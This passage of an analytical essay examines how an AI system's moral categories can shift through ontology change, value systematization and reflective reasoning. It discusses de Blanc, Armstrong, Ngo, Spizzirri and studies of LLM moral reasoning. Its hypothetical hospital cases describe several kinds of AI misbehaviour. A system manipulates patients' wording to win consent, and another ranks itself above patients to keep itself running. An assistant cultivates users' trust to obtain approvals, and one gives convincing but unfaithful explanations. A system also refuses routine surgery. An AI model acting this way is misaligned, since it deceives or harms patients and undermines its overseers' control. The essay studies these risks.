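D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here a penalty for predicting badly, added up over all states. If the true result is certain, the penalty is the logarithm of 1 divided by the probability that the prediction gave it. A perfect prediction costs nothing, and one that gave the true result 36% costs about 1. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in each of the two signal terms, which makes the tables the wrong size to multiply. The version above follows the paper's prose.)

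De Blanc tried the method on one example, an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four squares. It can step left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers the corridor has five squares. A program started with random maps and kept making small changes that lowered the total. It got stuck at several different answers, and de Blanc reports the best of ten runs. The last column below applies his map to a goal he didn't consider, standing on the third of the original four squares.

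| New square | Old squares it translates to | Utility, if the goal was the right end | Utility, if the goal was old square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | half 2, half 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right end, as most people would say it should. The translation works even though it predicts poorly in the middle of the corridor. A step to the right from the new middle square takes the agent to square 4, but if the agent predicts this step through the old ontology, using de Blanc's two maps, it gives square 4 a probability of only 36% and the right end 50%.

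The last column shows what the method would do to a moral category. If old square 3 were the category "killing", the method would count an act that falls between two old kinds as half a killing. The half comes from the symmetry of the corridor, not from any judgment that such an act is half as bad.

The method also matches states by what they predict, whereas Yudkowsky argued that people draw moral boundaries where prediction gives no reason to. Prediction is sometimes enough to tell morally different states apart. The method would not translate anaesthesia as death, however the new ontology described the brain, because an anaesthetised patient wakes up and a dead one doesn't. But if two states look alike and lead to the same things, the method treats them as interchangeable, even if people care enormously about the difference. This problem didn't arise in the corridor, because the agent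 could see what it cared about.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says he intended it as a start on the subject. The method applies only to finite state models and is too slow to compute for large ones. He leaves open what to do if the agent gets new sensors, if the two ontologies divide time into steps of different lengths, or if the world is continuous. He also suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes.

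A trained neural network adds another difficulty because it doesn't come with a list of states. De Blanc imagined programmers writing out a family of ontologies and translating the goal into all of them before switching the agent on, which the hospital's developers couldn't do. Even saying that a network has changed its ontology takes some interpretation, because in most networks training changes only the connection weights and leaves the input format and wiring the same.

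### When one feature becomes several

Stuart Armstrong later described a more general problem he calls "model splintering", in which a system moves from one imperfect model of the world to another and an idea that was clear in the first becomes ambiguous or breaks down in the second. A chemist who models every gas by its pressure, volume and temperature can treat "a litre of gas" under standard conditions as one thing. In a finer model, a litre of nitrogen and a litre of oxygen are different things, because they behave slightly differently. If somebody had promised to pay for "gas", they couldn't tell from the finer model which gases the promise covered.

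The post *model splintering formalism* defines a model as a set of features, a set of environments and a probability distribution. In the hospital's first model, "dead" could be a single feature because the heart, breathing and brain always stopped together, and the model gave almost no probability to environments where they didn't. A finer model replaces that feature with three. A rule written for "dead" then has to apply to one of them or to some combination, and the old cases don't determine which.

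This definition also distinguishes redescription, in which the system's features change, from the failures on new cases, which came from distribution shift. The researchers who moved the coin in CoinRun changed which environments the agent encountered but left its features alone. A hospital system that starts to track brain activity changes its features, even if it sees the same patients as before. Developers would therefore need to monitor incoming cases to catch distribution shift and the system itself to catch redescription.

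In AXRP's podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Daniel Filan asked Armstrong whether his ideas were about learning something new about how the world works, or also about entering slightly unfamiliar situations. Armstrong answered that these lie on a continuum, with changes of ontology at one end. That seems right for real systems, which usually meet new cases and refine their features at the same time. Armstrong also said that an old concept sometimes has one clear extension and sometimes several possible ones, or a mixture. His proposed remedy, concept extrapolation, is an attempt to make systems handle both kinds of case.

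Some changes of ontology are much more dangerous than others. Armstrong (2011), in *AI ontology crises*, offered an informal typology in the same year as de Blanc's paper. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, a philosophy thesis, arranges the cases by how the new description relates to the old, using three terms from the philosophy of science:

- Simple reduction: each old term has a counterpart in the new theory, as the temperature of a gas corresponds to the average energy of its molecules. A rule about temperature survives this without trouble.
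- Multiple realizability: one old kind turns out to consist of many new kinds. If quite different nervous systems can produce pain, a rule against causing pain needs a decision about which of them count.
- Incommensurability: the two theories divide the world so differently that no term-by-term translation exists, and a method like de Blanc's can find only a poor map.

The LessWrong entry instead describes what the agent might do afterwards. It may keep pursuing goals that no longer fit, which the entry calls an existential risk in the worst case. It may stop understanding the world altogether, and so pose no threat. Or it may re-evaluate its goals, perhaps by a method like de Blanc's, and still behave very badly. The entry adds that people may not notice the change until something goes wrong. A system that no longer understood the world at all would at least be easy to notice. The comparison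 with a believer's crisis is misleading here, because the believer feels the crisis, while a system whose features splinter might pick one of the pieces and carry on.

### Two cases from the hospital

Both of these cases are invented, to show how the mechanism could affect a moral category.

In the first, the hospital's system has learned that an act is a killing if the patient no longer exists afterwards. The rule fits all the labels and sounds like something a doctor might say. The hospital then buys a machine that scans a body in complete detail, destroying it in the process, and builds an exact replica next door. It also starts to keep scans on file, taken by a gentler method. What the rule says now depends on what the system takes a patient to be:

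| What a patient is | Deep anaesthesia | Destructive scan and replica | Lethal injection, with a scan on file |
|---|---|---|---|
| A living body | Treatment | Killing | Killing |
| An unbroken process in the brain | Killing | Killing | Killing |
| A pattern of information | Treatment | Transfer | Loss of one copy |

The destructive scan is a new case. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether the person who leaves such a machine is the same person who entered it. If the hospital's doctors also disagree, there is no intended classification for the system to diverge from.

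The lethal injection is more worrying, because it was in the original records and the doctors labelled it killing. The injection itself is unchanged, but the system no longer counts it as killing because the patient's pattern still exists in a file on a disk. If the system counted a pattern as a patient only while it was running, the injection would still be a killing. The two versions might make identical medical predictions, so success at medicine would not favor the safer one.

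De Blanc's method would do fairly well at first. The replica walks, talks and answers to the patient's name, so the method would translate it as "patient alive". It would translate a corpse with a scan on file as "patient dead", because the corpse does nothing. But if the hospital began to rebuild people routinely from their scans, a corpse with a scan would be in an unresponsive state that usually leads back to a living patient. That is structurally very close to anaesthesia.

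The second case is about consent. The system has learned that a patient consents if the patient hears the facts and says yes. When a doctor explains a certain operation in the usual way, 40 patients in 100 agree to it. The rebuilt system can predict how each patient will respond to different ways of asking. For each one, it chooses a true wording, a time of day and a tone of voice that make a yes more likely, and 95 in 100 agree. The system counts all 95 as consenting because they heard the facts and said yes, but at least 55 of them would have said no to the doctor.

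The system used to model a yes as something the patient supplied. It now models the yes as an effect of its own choice of words, much as blood pressure is an effect of the dose. If the rule still counts every yes, "consent" comes to cover manipulation. The system might even skip the question when it is 99% sure of the answer, somewhat as doctors treat unconscious emergency patients on the assumption that they would agree.

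The opposite error is also possible. A doctor's wording and bedside manner affect a patient's answer too, and a system that noticed this might conclude that nobody has ever really consented to anything and refuse to approve routine surgery. Either way, a system that sees every reply as the product of causes has no obvious way to draw the old line between persuading and manipulating.

Sotala and Yampolskiy describe an extreme form of the same problem. A machine whose goal is to satisfy people's preferences might modify their brains to make their desires as easy as possible to satisfy, and everyone would then sincerely report getting what they wanted.

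### Why learning about atoms didn't abolish persons

People's picture of the world has also changed, and their morals have mostly survived. They learned that they consist of atoms, that the atoms obey laws that make no reference to persons, and that their bodies replace much of their material over the years, but they still counted the same acts as murder. If such a large change left the category of "person" roughly intact, the argument from redescription may be too strong, because it would imply that this category should have shifted too.

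The concept of a person survived the arrival of atomic theory because people could already identify persons without physics, for instance by pointing at one. The theory had to account for the things they were pointing at, and "person" came to refer to whatever arrangement of atoms those things turned out to be. An AI system could tie its concepts to known examples in the same way. Its developers can keep the twelve thousand labelled cases and retest the system on them after every upgrade, which would immediately reveal any recorded amputation that had moved from "treatment" to "harm".

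Language models have another advantage because they learn everyday talk about people as well as physics. A physicist can describe a friend as a cloud of particles and still treat her as a person. A larger model might likewise keep the everyday concept of a person however good its physics gets, and it could then use that concept to interpret instructions that contain the word "person".

This may not carry over, for two reasons. First, the labelled cases only constrain how the system judges the features they contain. No old record of a lethal injection mentions a scan on file, so the system could judge every old case correctly in the rerun and still approve the injection once the scans exist. Second, people's judgements rested partly on reactions that persisted when their beliefs changed. A surgeon who learns that pain is a pattern of nerve signals still flinches at a scream. Nobody knows whether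 a trained system has anything that would keep its verdicts stable while its model of the world changed.

Atomic theory changed how people described one another without at first changing much about what they could do to one another. When technology did separate features that used to occur together, the category changed. Before mechanical ventilators, doctors had little need to say whether death was the end of the heartbeat or the end of the brain. Once ventilators could keep a body going without a working brain, a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed in 1968 that permanent loss of brain function should count as death. Many countries changed their laws, though some people still reject the idea. The change took years of public argument, and those who consider it a success mostly use the new concept themselves.

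People have also done harm by redescribing familiar things. In seventeenth-century France, some followers of Descartes came to believe that animals were machines without feeling. A memoir of the period describes them beating dogs with indifference and comparing the cries to the noise of a spring in a clock. They could have done this without giving up any rule against causing needless pain, because they believed that beating a dog caused no pain.

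### When the system changes the world it describes

The discussion so far has assumed that the system's description of the world improves while the world itself stays the same. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that an advanced AI also changes the world its values were written for. He starts from the frame problem, which the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes identified in 1969. This is the problem of how a reasoning system can work out what an action changes and what it leaves unchanged. The philosopher Daniel Dennett later widened it to how a system can tell which features of the world are relevant at all. Spizzirri's "extended frame problem" is that any fixed encoding of values will eventually misfit the situations the system itself creates, because the system can't foresee what will be relevant in a world it hasn't yet created.

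In one of his two main examples, developers train a system to be transparent, meaning that it should explain its reasoning clearly. It becomes so good at explaining that it can give clear, convincing accounts that don't reflect what it computed. "Transparency" could then mean either clear explanation, which the system provides, or faithful explanation, which it may not provide. In the other example, an assistant has learned to get explicit approval before any consequential action. It becomes part of its users' daily lives and cultivates their trust, since trusting users are easier to assist, and they start to approve things they would once have refused. The assistant still gets explicit approval, but that approval may no longer reflect a free choice, as it was supposed to.

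Spizzirri argues that this differs from ordinary distribution shift. He says that distribution shift is statistical, and that developers can in principle detect it and retrain on new data. Here the categories themselves change meaning, and new data wouldn't help because people would still express their preferences in the old vocabulary.

His examples don't quite support that. Long before AI, English courts used the doctrine of undue influence to set aside agreements that one person had obtained by abusing another's trust. People also knew that a fluent explanation of one's own behaviour can be a rationalisation. Most designers, if asked, would readily have said that approval won by grooming the user isn't what they meant by consent. So the distinction already existed, but the training cases happened not to contain it. That makes the consent example much like the heartbeat rule, and retraining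 could help if people labelled some of the new cases. Spizzirri explains the distinction in plain English, which suggests that the labellers could grasp it too.

His claim that the system causes the shift is stronger. When a new drug comes onto the market, the hospital's system has not caused the new cases it has to judge. An assistant that influences its users creates the cases and also helps shape the judgment of the people who will label them. If developers ask those users whether the assistant has manipulated them, the users it has influenced most may be the most likely to say no. Retraining on their answers would then reinforce the wider meaning of "consent". Ordinary distribution shift doesn't usually corrupt the labels that developers need to correct it.

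In some cases, nobody may have an answer yet. When people first ask whether an agreement between two AI assistants binds the humans they act for, old labels won't settle the question, and new labels will only show that people disagree. There is then no intended classification for the system to diverge from, though it can still do something people later regret.

Spizzirri agrees that continually updating the system is the right direction, but says that each update only replaces one fixed target with a newer one, which the system then optimises until the next update. He wants systems whose whole framework for understanding values can change through continuing interaction with people, though he admits that nobody knows whether this is achievable. He also accepts that fixed values are often adequate for narrow tools under outside supervision. If the hospital's system only drafted care plans for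 doctors to read, the gap between updates would matter much less than if it ran the wards.

His remedy would soon create a problem for the hospital, because a system that can revise the framework through which it understands "consent" can make that framework worse as well as better. Its developers would need some way to tell the two apart.

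## How reasoning can lead a system to revise its moral categories

Reasoning can lead a system to move a case into another category even when neither the case nor its description has changed. Suppose a hospital's system has learned from doctors that switching off a ventilator at the patient's request is treatment, and that giving a lethal injection at the patient's request is killing. It has also learned the principle that two acts with the same motive, consent and outcome belong in the same category. If the two acts match in these respects, the system can't consistently keep both verdicts and the principle. It could call both acts killing, call both treatment, or give up the principle and hold that ending a life differs from allowing one to end. Each of these positions is consistent, and people have defended all of them.

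Philosophers call this way of settling conflicts reflective equilibrium. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) traces it to John Rawls in 1971 and describes it as repeatedly revising one's principles and judgements about cases until they no longer conflict. The method has a good rationale, since inconsistent judgements can't all be right, but noticing a conflict doesn't reveal which judgement is wrong.

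### Three judgements that cannot all stand

Moral status is how much a being's interests count for its own sake. Many people would accept each of these claims:

1. Moral status rises with mental capacity.
2. All humans have equal moral status.
3. Humans differ in mental capacity.

If Ann has more mental capacity than Ben, the first claim implies that she has a higher status, and the second implies that she does not. The third claim is clearly true, since newborns have less mental capacity than adults, so resolving the conflict means rejecting or revising one of the other two.

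If a system drops the claim that moral status depends on mental capacity, people are protected, because a machine doesn't gain status over them by becoming more intelligent. If it instead drops the claim that all humans have equal status, it ranks humans by mental capacity, and a machine with more capacity than any of them ranks highest. In a power cut, a hospital's AI system would then have an argument for keeping itself running instead of a ventilator.

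A milder option is to amend the first claim so that status rises with capacity only up to a threshold. This still explains why a chimpanzee counts for more than an oyster. But a threshold low enough to include every newborn and every patient with severe brain damage will also include many animals. Philosophers call this the argument from marginal cases, and some conclude that people should treat animals much better. So even a revision that keeps all humans equal can change common moral judgments.

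The AI researcher Ben Goertzel noticed that a program can end up a long way from where it started. Goertzel (2010), in *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, describes experiments with a probabilistic reasoning system called PLN. He gave it inconsistent beliefs and repaired them step by step, each time replacing one belief with another that fitted the rest better. The result was sometimes very different from the original set, even when a consistent set existed fairly close to it. He gives no figures, but a small invented example shows how this can happen. Let the hospital's system hold five judgements, with a number of points for its confidence in each:

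| Judgement | Confidence | Settling one conflict at a time | Smallest total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral status rises with mental capacity | 3 | keep | drop |
| All humans have equal status | 2 | drop | keep |
| A newborn's life counts as much as a surgeon's | 2 | drop | keep |
| The life of a patient with advanced dementia counts as much as a surgeon's | 2 | drop | keep |
| A patient's life counts for more than the machine's continued operation | 2 | drop | keep |

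Given the facts about who has how much mental capacity, the first judgement conflicts with each of the other four, which are compatible with one another. Dropping only the first would resolve every conflict and lose 3 points. But if the system takes the conflicts one at a time and always drops the judgement it trusts less, it keeps the first judgement each time, by 3 points to 2, and drops the other four, losing 8 points in total. Each step removes a real inconsistency, but the system ends up with only one of its five judgements.

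Designers could instead tell the system to minimise the total loss. Goertzel proposes something similar for a whole population, which is to search for a set of goals and beliefs that is consistent, compact, supported by evidence and, on average, similar to what people already hold. But what counts as "similar" depends on the measure. If the system had 9 points of confidence in the first judgement, dropping it would lose more points than dropping the other four, and ranking people by capacity would give the smallest loss. If the designers counted judgements instead of points, the answer would reverse again. Goertzel accepts that his method has many adjustable settings of this kind and expects people to argue about them.

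### From many rules to one

The AI researcher Richard Ngo gives a reason to think that a machine might look for inconsistencies in its own values, even though people live with plenty in theirs. In *Value systematization*, he defines the title term as a process in which an agent learns to represent its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. He compares it with the way physicists came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. Unlike a new theory in physics, a new value has no data to fit, so it is constrained instead by what Ngo calls conservatism, the agent's tendency to preserve the values and goals it already has. On his account, systematisation is a trade-off between conservatism and simplicity.

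Ngo's clearest human example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as other people but end up caring mainly about maximising welfare. This gives them clear answers where the old intuitions were vague, along with some answers that most people find hard to accept. Ngo also mentions people who have come to judge morality mostly by harm, and who are much less likely than others to condemn a taboo act that hurts no one, such as eating the body of someone who had agreed to it before dying.

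In the hospital, the system starts with separate rules against killing, against harm without a larger benefit and against treatment without consent. It might come to represent all three as special cases of "maximise healthy years of life". The new value would fit most of the old records, because killing patients usually reduces healthy years. Then a healthy visitor arrives whose organs could save five patients. The visitor has 40 healthy years left and each patient would gain 30, so killing the visitor would add 5 × 30 − 40 = 110 healthy years. A system that gave more weight to conservatism would treat this result as a reason to reject the simplification.

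The change could also go unnoticed for a long time. Ngo points out that systematisation might preserve most of an agent's goals while changing which ones it values for their own sake and which as a means. Suppose the system used to respect a patient's refusal simply because it was the patient's decision, and now respects it because patients usually know what is good for them. Its verdicts will stay the same until it is sure that a patient has made a mistake.

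Ngo thinks systematising values can turn out well or badly. A system that values obedience and human morality might systematise them into doing what people would have wanted under ideal conditions. One that values emotional connection with people, or appearing trustworthy, might systematise that into gaining influence over them. He worries that developers would find it hard to predict or detect which was happening, especially if the system only worked out its values once it faced a new situation. He compares such a system to a politician who promises to govern well but thinks seriously about what to do with power only after winning.

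He suggests several causes. Neural networks tend towards simple solutions, and developers strengthen the tendency because it helps models generalise. If developers reward a system for explaining its intentions before it acts, it may come to favour intentions that it can justify quickly. Further training could also build the system's conclusions about how to trade one goal against another into its network.

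Some factors make such revision less likely. Training changes a network in small steps, and developers have reason to prevent big shifts because they make a product unreliable. Ngo expects early human-level systems to be more conservative than people, since a large network has less need than a brain to economise. He also describes the opposite process, in which values become narrower. A system that values resources, if retrained where money is the only resource, may end up valuing only money. His account is a sketch, and he says nobody had yet seen an AI system systematise even its beliefs at this level.

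Consistency doesn't require simplicity. When two precedents conflict, a court often finds a distinction between them, which makes the law more complicated. The hospital's system could deal with the visitor by adding an exception for people who weren't already dying, and it has enough memory for thousands of exceptions. A system will end up with one broad value only if it is under some pressure to be simple as well as consistent, and it's an open question how strong that pressure is in a large model's moral judgements.

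It also matters whether the developers or the system itself makes the repairs. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) compares the ordinary training of language models to moral reflection. The raw text supplies the first intuitions, human feedback refines them into considered judgements, and the model's resulting behaviour corresponds to its principles. Red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, exposes conflicts for developers to fix, so the developers decide which judgement to give up. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, doesn't count that as reflection by the machine, which would have to find inconsistencies in its own moral framework and revise it. Lu thinks current language models can't even derive the principles they ought to follow. That seems hasty, given that these models can write pages of moral argument. But the distinction between the developers'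 repairs and the machine's is useful, because a developer can at least choose to keep "all humans have equal status".

### When the system might be right

Suppose slaveholders in 1750 had trained a system on their own moral judgments. They would have labelled seizing and selling an African as trade, but doing the same to an Englishman as kidnapping. If the system had looked for a difference that justified the two labels and found none, it might have classified both acts as kidnapping. Almost everyone today would say it had corrected its designers' mistake, though the designers would have thought it was malfunctioning. Yet its reasoning has the same form as the reasoning about ventilators and injections.

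In this example, "intended" could refer to what the designers would say today if asked, what they would say after hearing the arguments and thinking them through, or what is actually right. The slaveholders' system diverges from the intended classification in the first sense, perhaps not in the second, and not in the third. A developer who adopts the first sense preserves today's mistakes, but using the third requires already knowing what is right. These problems make the second sense attractive, and the best-known proposal for guiding a powerful AI by human values relies on it.

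Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, suggested that an AI system should follow "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people we want to be. It should act on these wishes only where they converge among people. In his example, Fred wants to murder Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. If Fred became more like the person he hopes to be, he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

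Goertzel retells the story with a marriage in place of the murder. Fred wants to marry Susie and says she is smart and sexy. He also believes sex appeal is never a reason to marry, and a calmer future Fred would be disgusted with him. By the same reasoning, the marriage isn't part of Fred's volition, though Goertzel supposes most people would be extremely wary of a machine that told them so. People readily accept the correction in the murder case because they already think murder is wrong, so the marriage case is a fairer test of whether they trust the method.

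Goertzel also objects that a person with inconsistent wishes could develop into many different future people, depending on experience and chance. The machine could average them, but different kinds of average may give different answers. Sotala and Yampolskiy also note that there may be several valid ways to extrapolate people's values, with no objective grounds for choosing between them. A series of repairs can likewise end in different places. In the example of moral status, dropping the first claim, dropping the second and adding a threshold lead to three different end points, and someone who has reached one of them may feel no need to change their view. Researchers have begun to build computer models of reflective equilibrium. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* describes several, some prompted by the question of when different people's equilibria converge.

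Reflection can lead to a stable end point that is bad, such as a world that ranks people below machines, so somebody still has to tell the good end points from the bad ones. If every end point were good, it might not matter which one reflection led to. The system also has to behave safely while it is still working out what people would want, which Sotala and Yampolskiy consider a serious difficulty for the proposal.

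More modestly, the hospital's system could explain its argument about ventilators to the doctors and leave the old verdict in place until they decide. This keeps real people in charge and lets them work through their own mistakes, which Goertzel regards as an essential part of being human. It works only if the doctors can follow the argument and the system doesn't manipulate them into agreeing.

After the program AlphaGo beat the best human Go players, professionals studied its unfamiliar moves and adopted some of them. Lu thinks a machine with its own ethics might influence people in a similar way. But Go players could check whether an odd move helped win games, whereas people can only check an odd moral verdict against other moral judgements, some of which the machine may also propose revising.

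### Would able reasoners agree?

If good reasoners all arrived at the same moral answers, having several possible end points would be much less of a problem. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, trace the hope for such agreement to Socrates, who held that virtue is a kind of knowledge and that nobody knowingly does wrong, and to Kant, who grounded moral agency in rationality. Many moral realists, who think that moral facts exist regardless of what anyone believes, would expect a more intelligent agent to be better at discovering them. Some philosophers add that a rational agent who recognises a moral reason must be motivated by it.

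The philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to derive a duty to respect others' rights from consistency alone. He argued that an agent pursuing any purpose needs freedom and well-being, so it must claim a right to them. Its only ground for the claim is that it is an agent, so it must grant every other agent the same right or contradict itself. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, the researcher András Kornai suggested that, if this argument is sound, advanced AI systems would respect human freedom and well-being. Critics usually attack the move from needing something to claiming a right to it. For example, a machine that needs electricity to function may not believe that others have a duty to supply it.

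Nick Bostrom and Stuart Armstrong defended the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any final goal can be combined with a high level of intelligence. Armstrong compared the hope that intelligence will bring morality to asking how good a chess computer must become before it starts to feed the hungry. Myers and Everett connect the thesis to the gap between "is" and "ought", because an agent cannot work out what to aim for from facts about the world unless it already has some value or goal.

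A moral realist can accept much of this. A system might discover moral facts and still not be motivated by them, just as the rebuilt hospital system might predict the doctors' verdicts without using them. Even if capable reasoners converged on the moral facts, they would reach the intended classification only if those facts supported it. If moral status rose with mental capacity, for example, they would rank humans below a more intelligent machine.

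The orthogonality thesis is only a claim about what is possible, and Myers and Everett point out that it allows intelligence and good values to go together in practice. They attribute the closer agreement of some more capable models with people mostly to deliberate safety training. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that the thesis doesn't apply to language models at all, because they absorb human values from the same text that gives them their knowledge. He adds that any intelligence needs values to tell which facts are relevant to a problem. This is a good reason to expect a language model to start out with moral categories close to human ones, but a weaker reason to expect it to keep them after reflecting on them. Human writing includes arguments both for equality and for ranking people by ability, so a model trained on it learns those inconsistencies too.

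The economist Scott Sumner is more optimistic, according to *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?*, a reply to remarks he made in a public conversation with the AI safety researcher Nate Soares. The reply describes Sumner as cautiously hopeful that the pattern he sees, in which more intelligent agents are also more ethical, will continue when AIs become smarter than humans.

The reply splits his view into two claims. The first, which it gives a probability of over 90%, is that the world will belong to agents that cooperate and have an ethics at least as advanced as ours. The second, that these agents will cooperate with humans too, is much less certain. People's moral concern has widened over time, but they judge the trend by their current standards, which would make a passing fashion look much like lasting progress. The reply also discusses how humans treat animals with very different minds.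 Most people seem to know about the ethical objections to factory-farmed chicken, but cost appears to influence what they do more than moral insight does. The treatment of animals seems to improve a little with greater wealth but not with greater intelligence.

Sotala and Yampolskiy give a related reason for doubt. Parties of similar power benefit from cooperating because each can punish the other. A much more powerful AI might have nothing to gain from treating people well, and a group of such AIs could cooperate with one another while exploiting humans. They cite psychological research in which people who felt powerful placed less value on those with less power and felt less compassion for their suffering. The history of widening concern shows that reclassification can be right, but it doesn't show whether a powerful system would extend its concern to people.

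Many people seem to assume that a more intelligent machine is also more moral. In nine studies with 3,895 participants, Myers and Everett found that people infer moral qualities from a machine's intelligence. In two of their pilot studies, participants rated an AI as more moral after reading that a breakthrough had made it more intelligent. This is a problem for any plan that lets people approve a system's revisions to its moral categories. Doctors at a hospital, for example, might accept a bad argument because an intelligent machine made it.

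### What current models do when they reason

Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can examine whether reasoning changes a model's values. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and mapped the answers onto ten broad values, such as power, tradition and universalism. They attribute a model's value profile to its trained network, the prompt and its step-by-step reasoning. A different prompt or reasoning could change some values, while others needed retraining.

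A single changed answer isn't good evidence that reasoning caused the change. Zhang and colleagues gave two leading models a subjective task, choosing an emoji to suit a message, and repeated each query five times. More than half of the queries got inconsistent answers, so they measured each model's values as a distribution over many answers. A shift in a model's value profile also doesn't mean that the model has reclassified anything, since it could give more weight to tradition and still put all of the hospital's old cases in the same categories as before.

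In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) measured how often models switch ethical frameworks while reasoning. They gave 1,200 moral scenarios to GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B and asked for four steps of reasoning followed by a verdict. Another model then divided 100 points for each step among five ethical frameworks, including Kantian duty, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. The framework with the most points counted as dominant. The "drift rate" is the share of moves between steps in which the dominant framework changed. For example, the sequence duty, duty, utility, duty has two switches in three moves, so its drift rate is 0.67.

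The average drift rate was between 0.55 and 0.58 for all three models, and only 16 to 18% of the reasoning chains kept a single dominant framework throughout. The models were still more consistent than random choice. A model that picked one of the five frameworks at random at each step would have a drift rate of 0.8 and would keep the same framework in fewer than 1% of chains.

A model can switch moral frameworks while reasoning and still reach the same verdict, because different frameworks often agree. Huang and colleagues give the example of a doctor who considers breaking a patient's confidentiality to prevent harm. One model might reason first from duty, then from the doctor's character, and finally from costs and benefits, while another weighs only consequences. Both might conclude that the doctor should break confidentiality. Switching affects the verdict only if the frameworks disagree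 about the case and the model follows the later one.

Many of the switches are also small. The dominant framework typically had only about 35 of the 100 points, so a slight change of emphasis could put another framework ahead. The instructions may also have caused some switches, since all three models shifted towards utilitarianism at the third step, where they had to consider several perspectives.

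Switching between moral frameworks doesn't seem to be bad reasoning in itself. Reasoning chains that kept one framework agreed with the benchmark's answers 63.8% of the time, compared with 61.8% for chains that switched at every step, though for Llama the chains that switched agreed more often. In a separate experiment with six OpenAI models, forcing them to use a single framework lowered accuracy from 60.8% to 53.4%. Mixing considerations may be part of judging a moral case well.

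Huang and colleagues also tested whether persuasion could change the models' verdicts. They took 20 reasoning chains that had kept to one moral framework and 20 that had drifted, and challenged each in three ways: with an appeal to authority, with emotional manipulation and by recasting the case in terms of consequences. The models reported changing their judgement, at least partly, in 88% of the challenges to drifting chains and 68% of the challenges to steady ones. The sample is small, but the high rate even for steady chains suggests that argument can change a model's verdict considerably, whether or not the argument is good.

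De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tested whether training a model to argue better would also make it judge better. They drew 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic program to check that each contained two duties that a person could fulfil separately but not together. A small model, Gemma-4 4B, wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from a given ethical framework. It then compared the arguments in pairs, and the researchers trained it to write more like the ones it had preferred.

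The model became more decisive. Reversing the order of the options in ambiguous moral choices from another test changed its verdict in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3%. But its moral judgement didn't improve. In personal disputes, it still sided with whoever was telling the story, whichever side that was, about 44% of the time. It accepted a user's slanted framing in 7.5% of cases, up from 5.2%, and its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. The training had rewarded words like "must" and "should" more than any other measured feature, so the model may have learned mainly to sound sure.

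*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* reports a more encouraging result, linking greater coherence in language models to greater accuracy and truthfulness, in theory and in experiments. The two findings are compatible. Giving the same answer in either order is a very weak form of consistency, which a model can achieve with bad answers as easily as with good ones. Making many judgements fit together can correct errors, because a wrong judgement will often conflict with several right ones. But this works only if most of the judgements were right to begin with. If a system started from the slaveholders' labels, the same process could instead remove the few correct verdicts.

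## Whether more capable models judge more like humans

The main argument against the worry is that some concepts fit the world better than others. If so, good learners that study the same world will end up with many of the same concepts, however much their designs differ. A system would then move closer to the human categories as it became more capable. The counting argument would also matter much less, because a good learner would never use most of the 2⁹²⁴ rules that fit a hundred labels.

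### Why good learners might share concepts

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a version of this idea called the natural abstraction hypothesis. He hypothesizes that most physical systems have a short summary containing nearly everything about them that matters at a distance. For example, a balloon contains too many gas molecules to track, but someone across the room can predict its behavior from a few numbers, such as its temperature, pressure and volume, because collisions soon scramble all other information about the gas. Wentworth also proposes that everyday human concepts are such summaries, and that a wide range of minds and machines would learn roughly the same ones.

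Some evidence suggests that different learners tend to form similar concepts. Nearly all children learn the same meaning of "dog" from a handful of examples, even though those examples fit a vast number of other categories. Image-recognition networks with different designs also tend to develop similar detectors for edges and curves. Wentworth and others have proved theorems about when short summaries exist, but only for idealised systems.

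In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola argued that neural networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they improve, because fewer representations work for all the tasks a capable network has to do. They compared networks by checking whether both treat the same items as similar. For example, they would take the ten photographs that one network places closest to a photograph of a beagle, and count how many are also among the ten closest in the other. Among 78 image networks, those that did well on more tasks resembled one another more. The researchers also compared how language models represent captions with how an image network represents the matching pictures, and found a closer match for language models that were better at predicting text. But the match reached only about 0.16 on a scale that goes up to 1, and they left open whether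 that is strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement.

Neither set of findings includes a test of moral categories. Death is a promising candidate for a shared concept, because dead people stop working and talking, and any system that predicts human affairs has to distinguish them from the living. The line between persuading and manipulating is less promising, because it depends more on what people care about. But people's concerns show up in the writing that language models learn to predict, so good predictors may also share the concept of "what people call killing", at least for the kinds of case that people have discussed.

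Even that wouldn't be enough to protect the hospital's patients, because the heartbeat rule uses a concept as natural as any in medicine. Convergence would give a system good concepts, but it wouldn't determine which of them its rule uses.

### Knowing a category and acting on it

A system that can predict the doctors' verdicts may still judge care plans by a different standard. Similarly, a tax adviser can know exactly what a legislature meant by "income" and use that knowledge to keep a client's earnings outside the law's literal definition.

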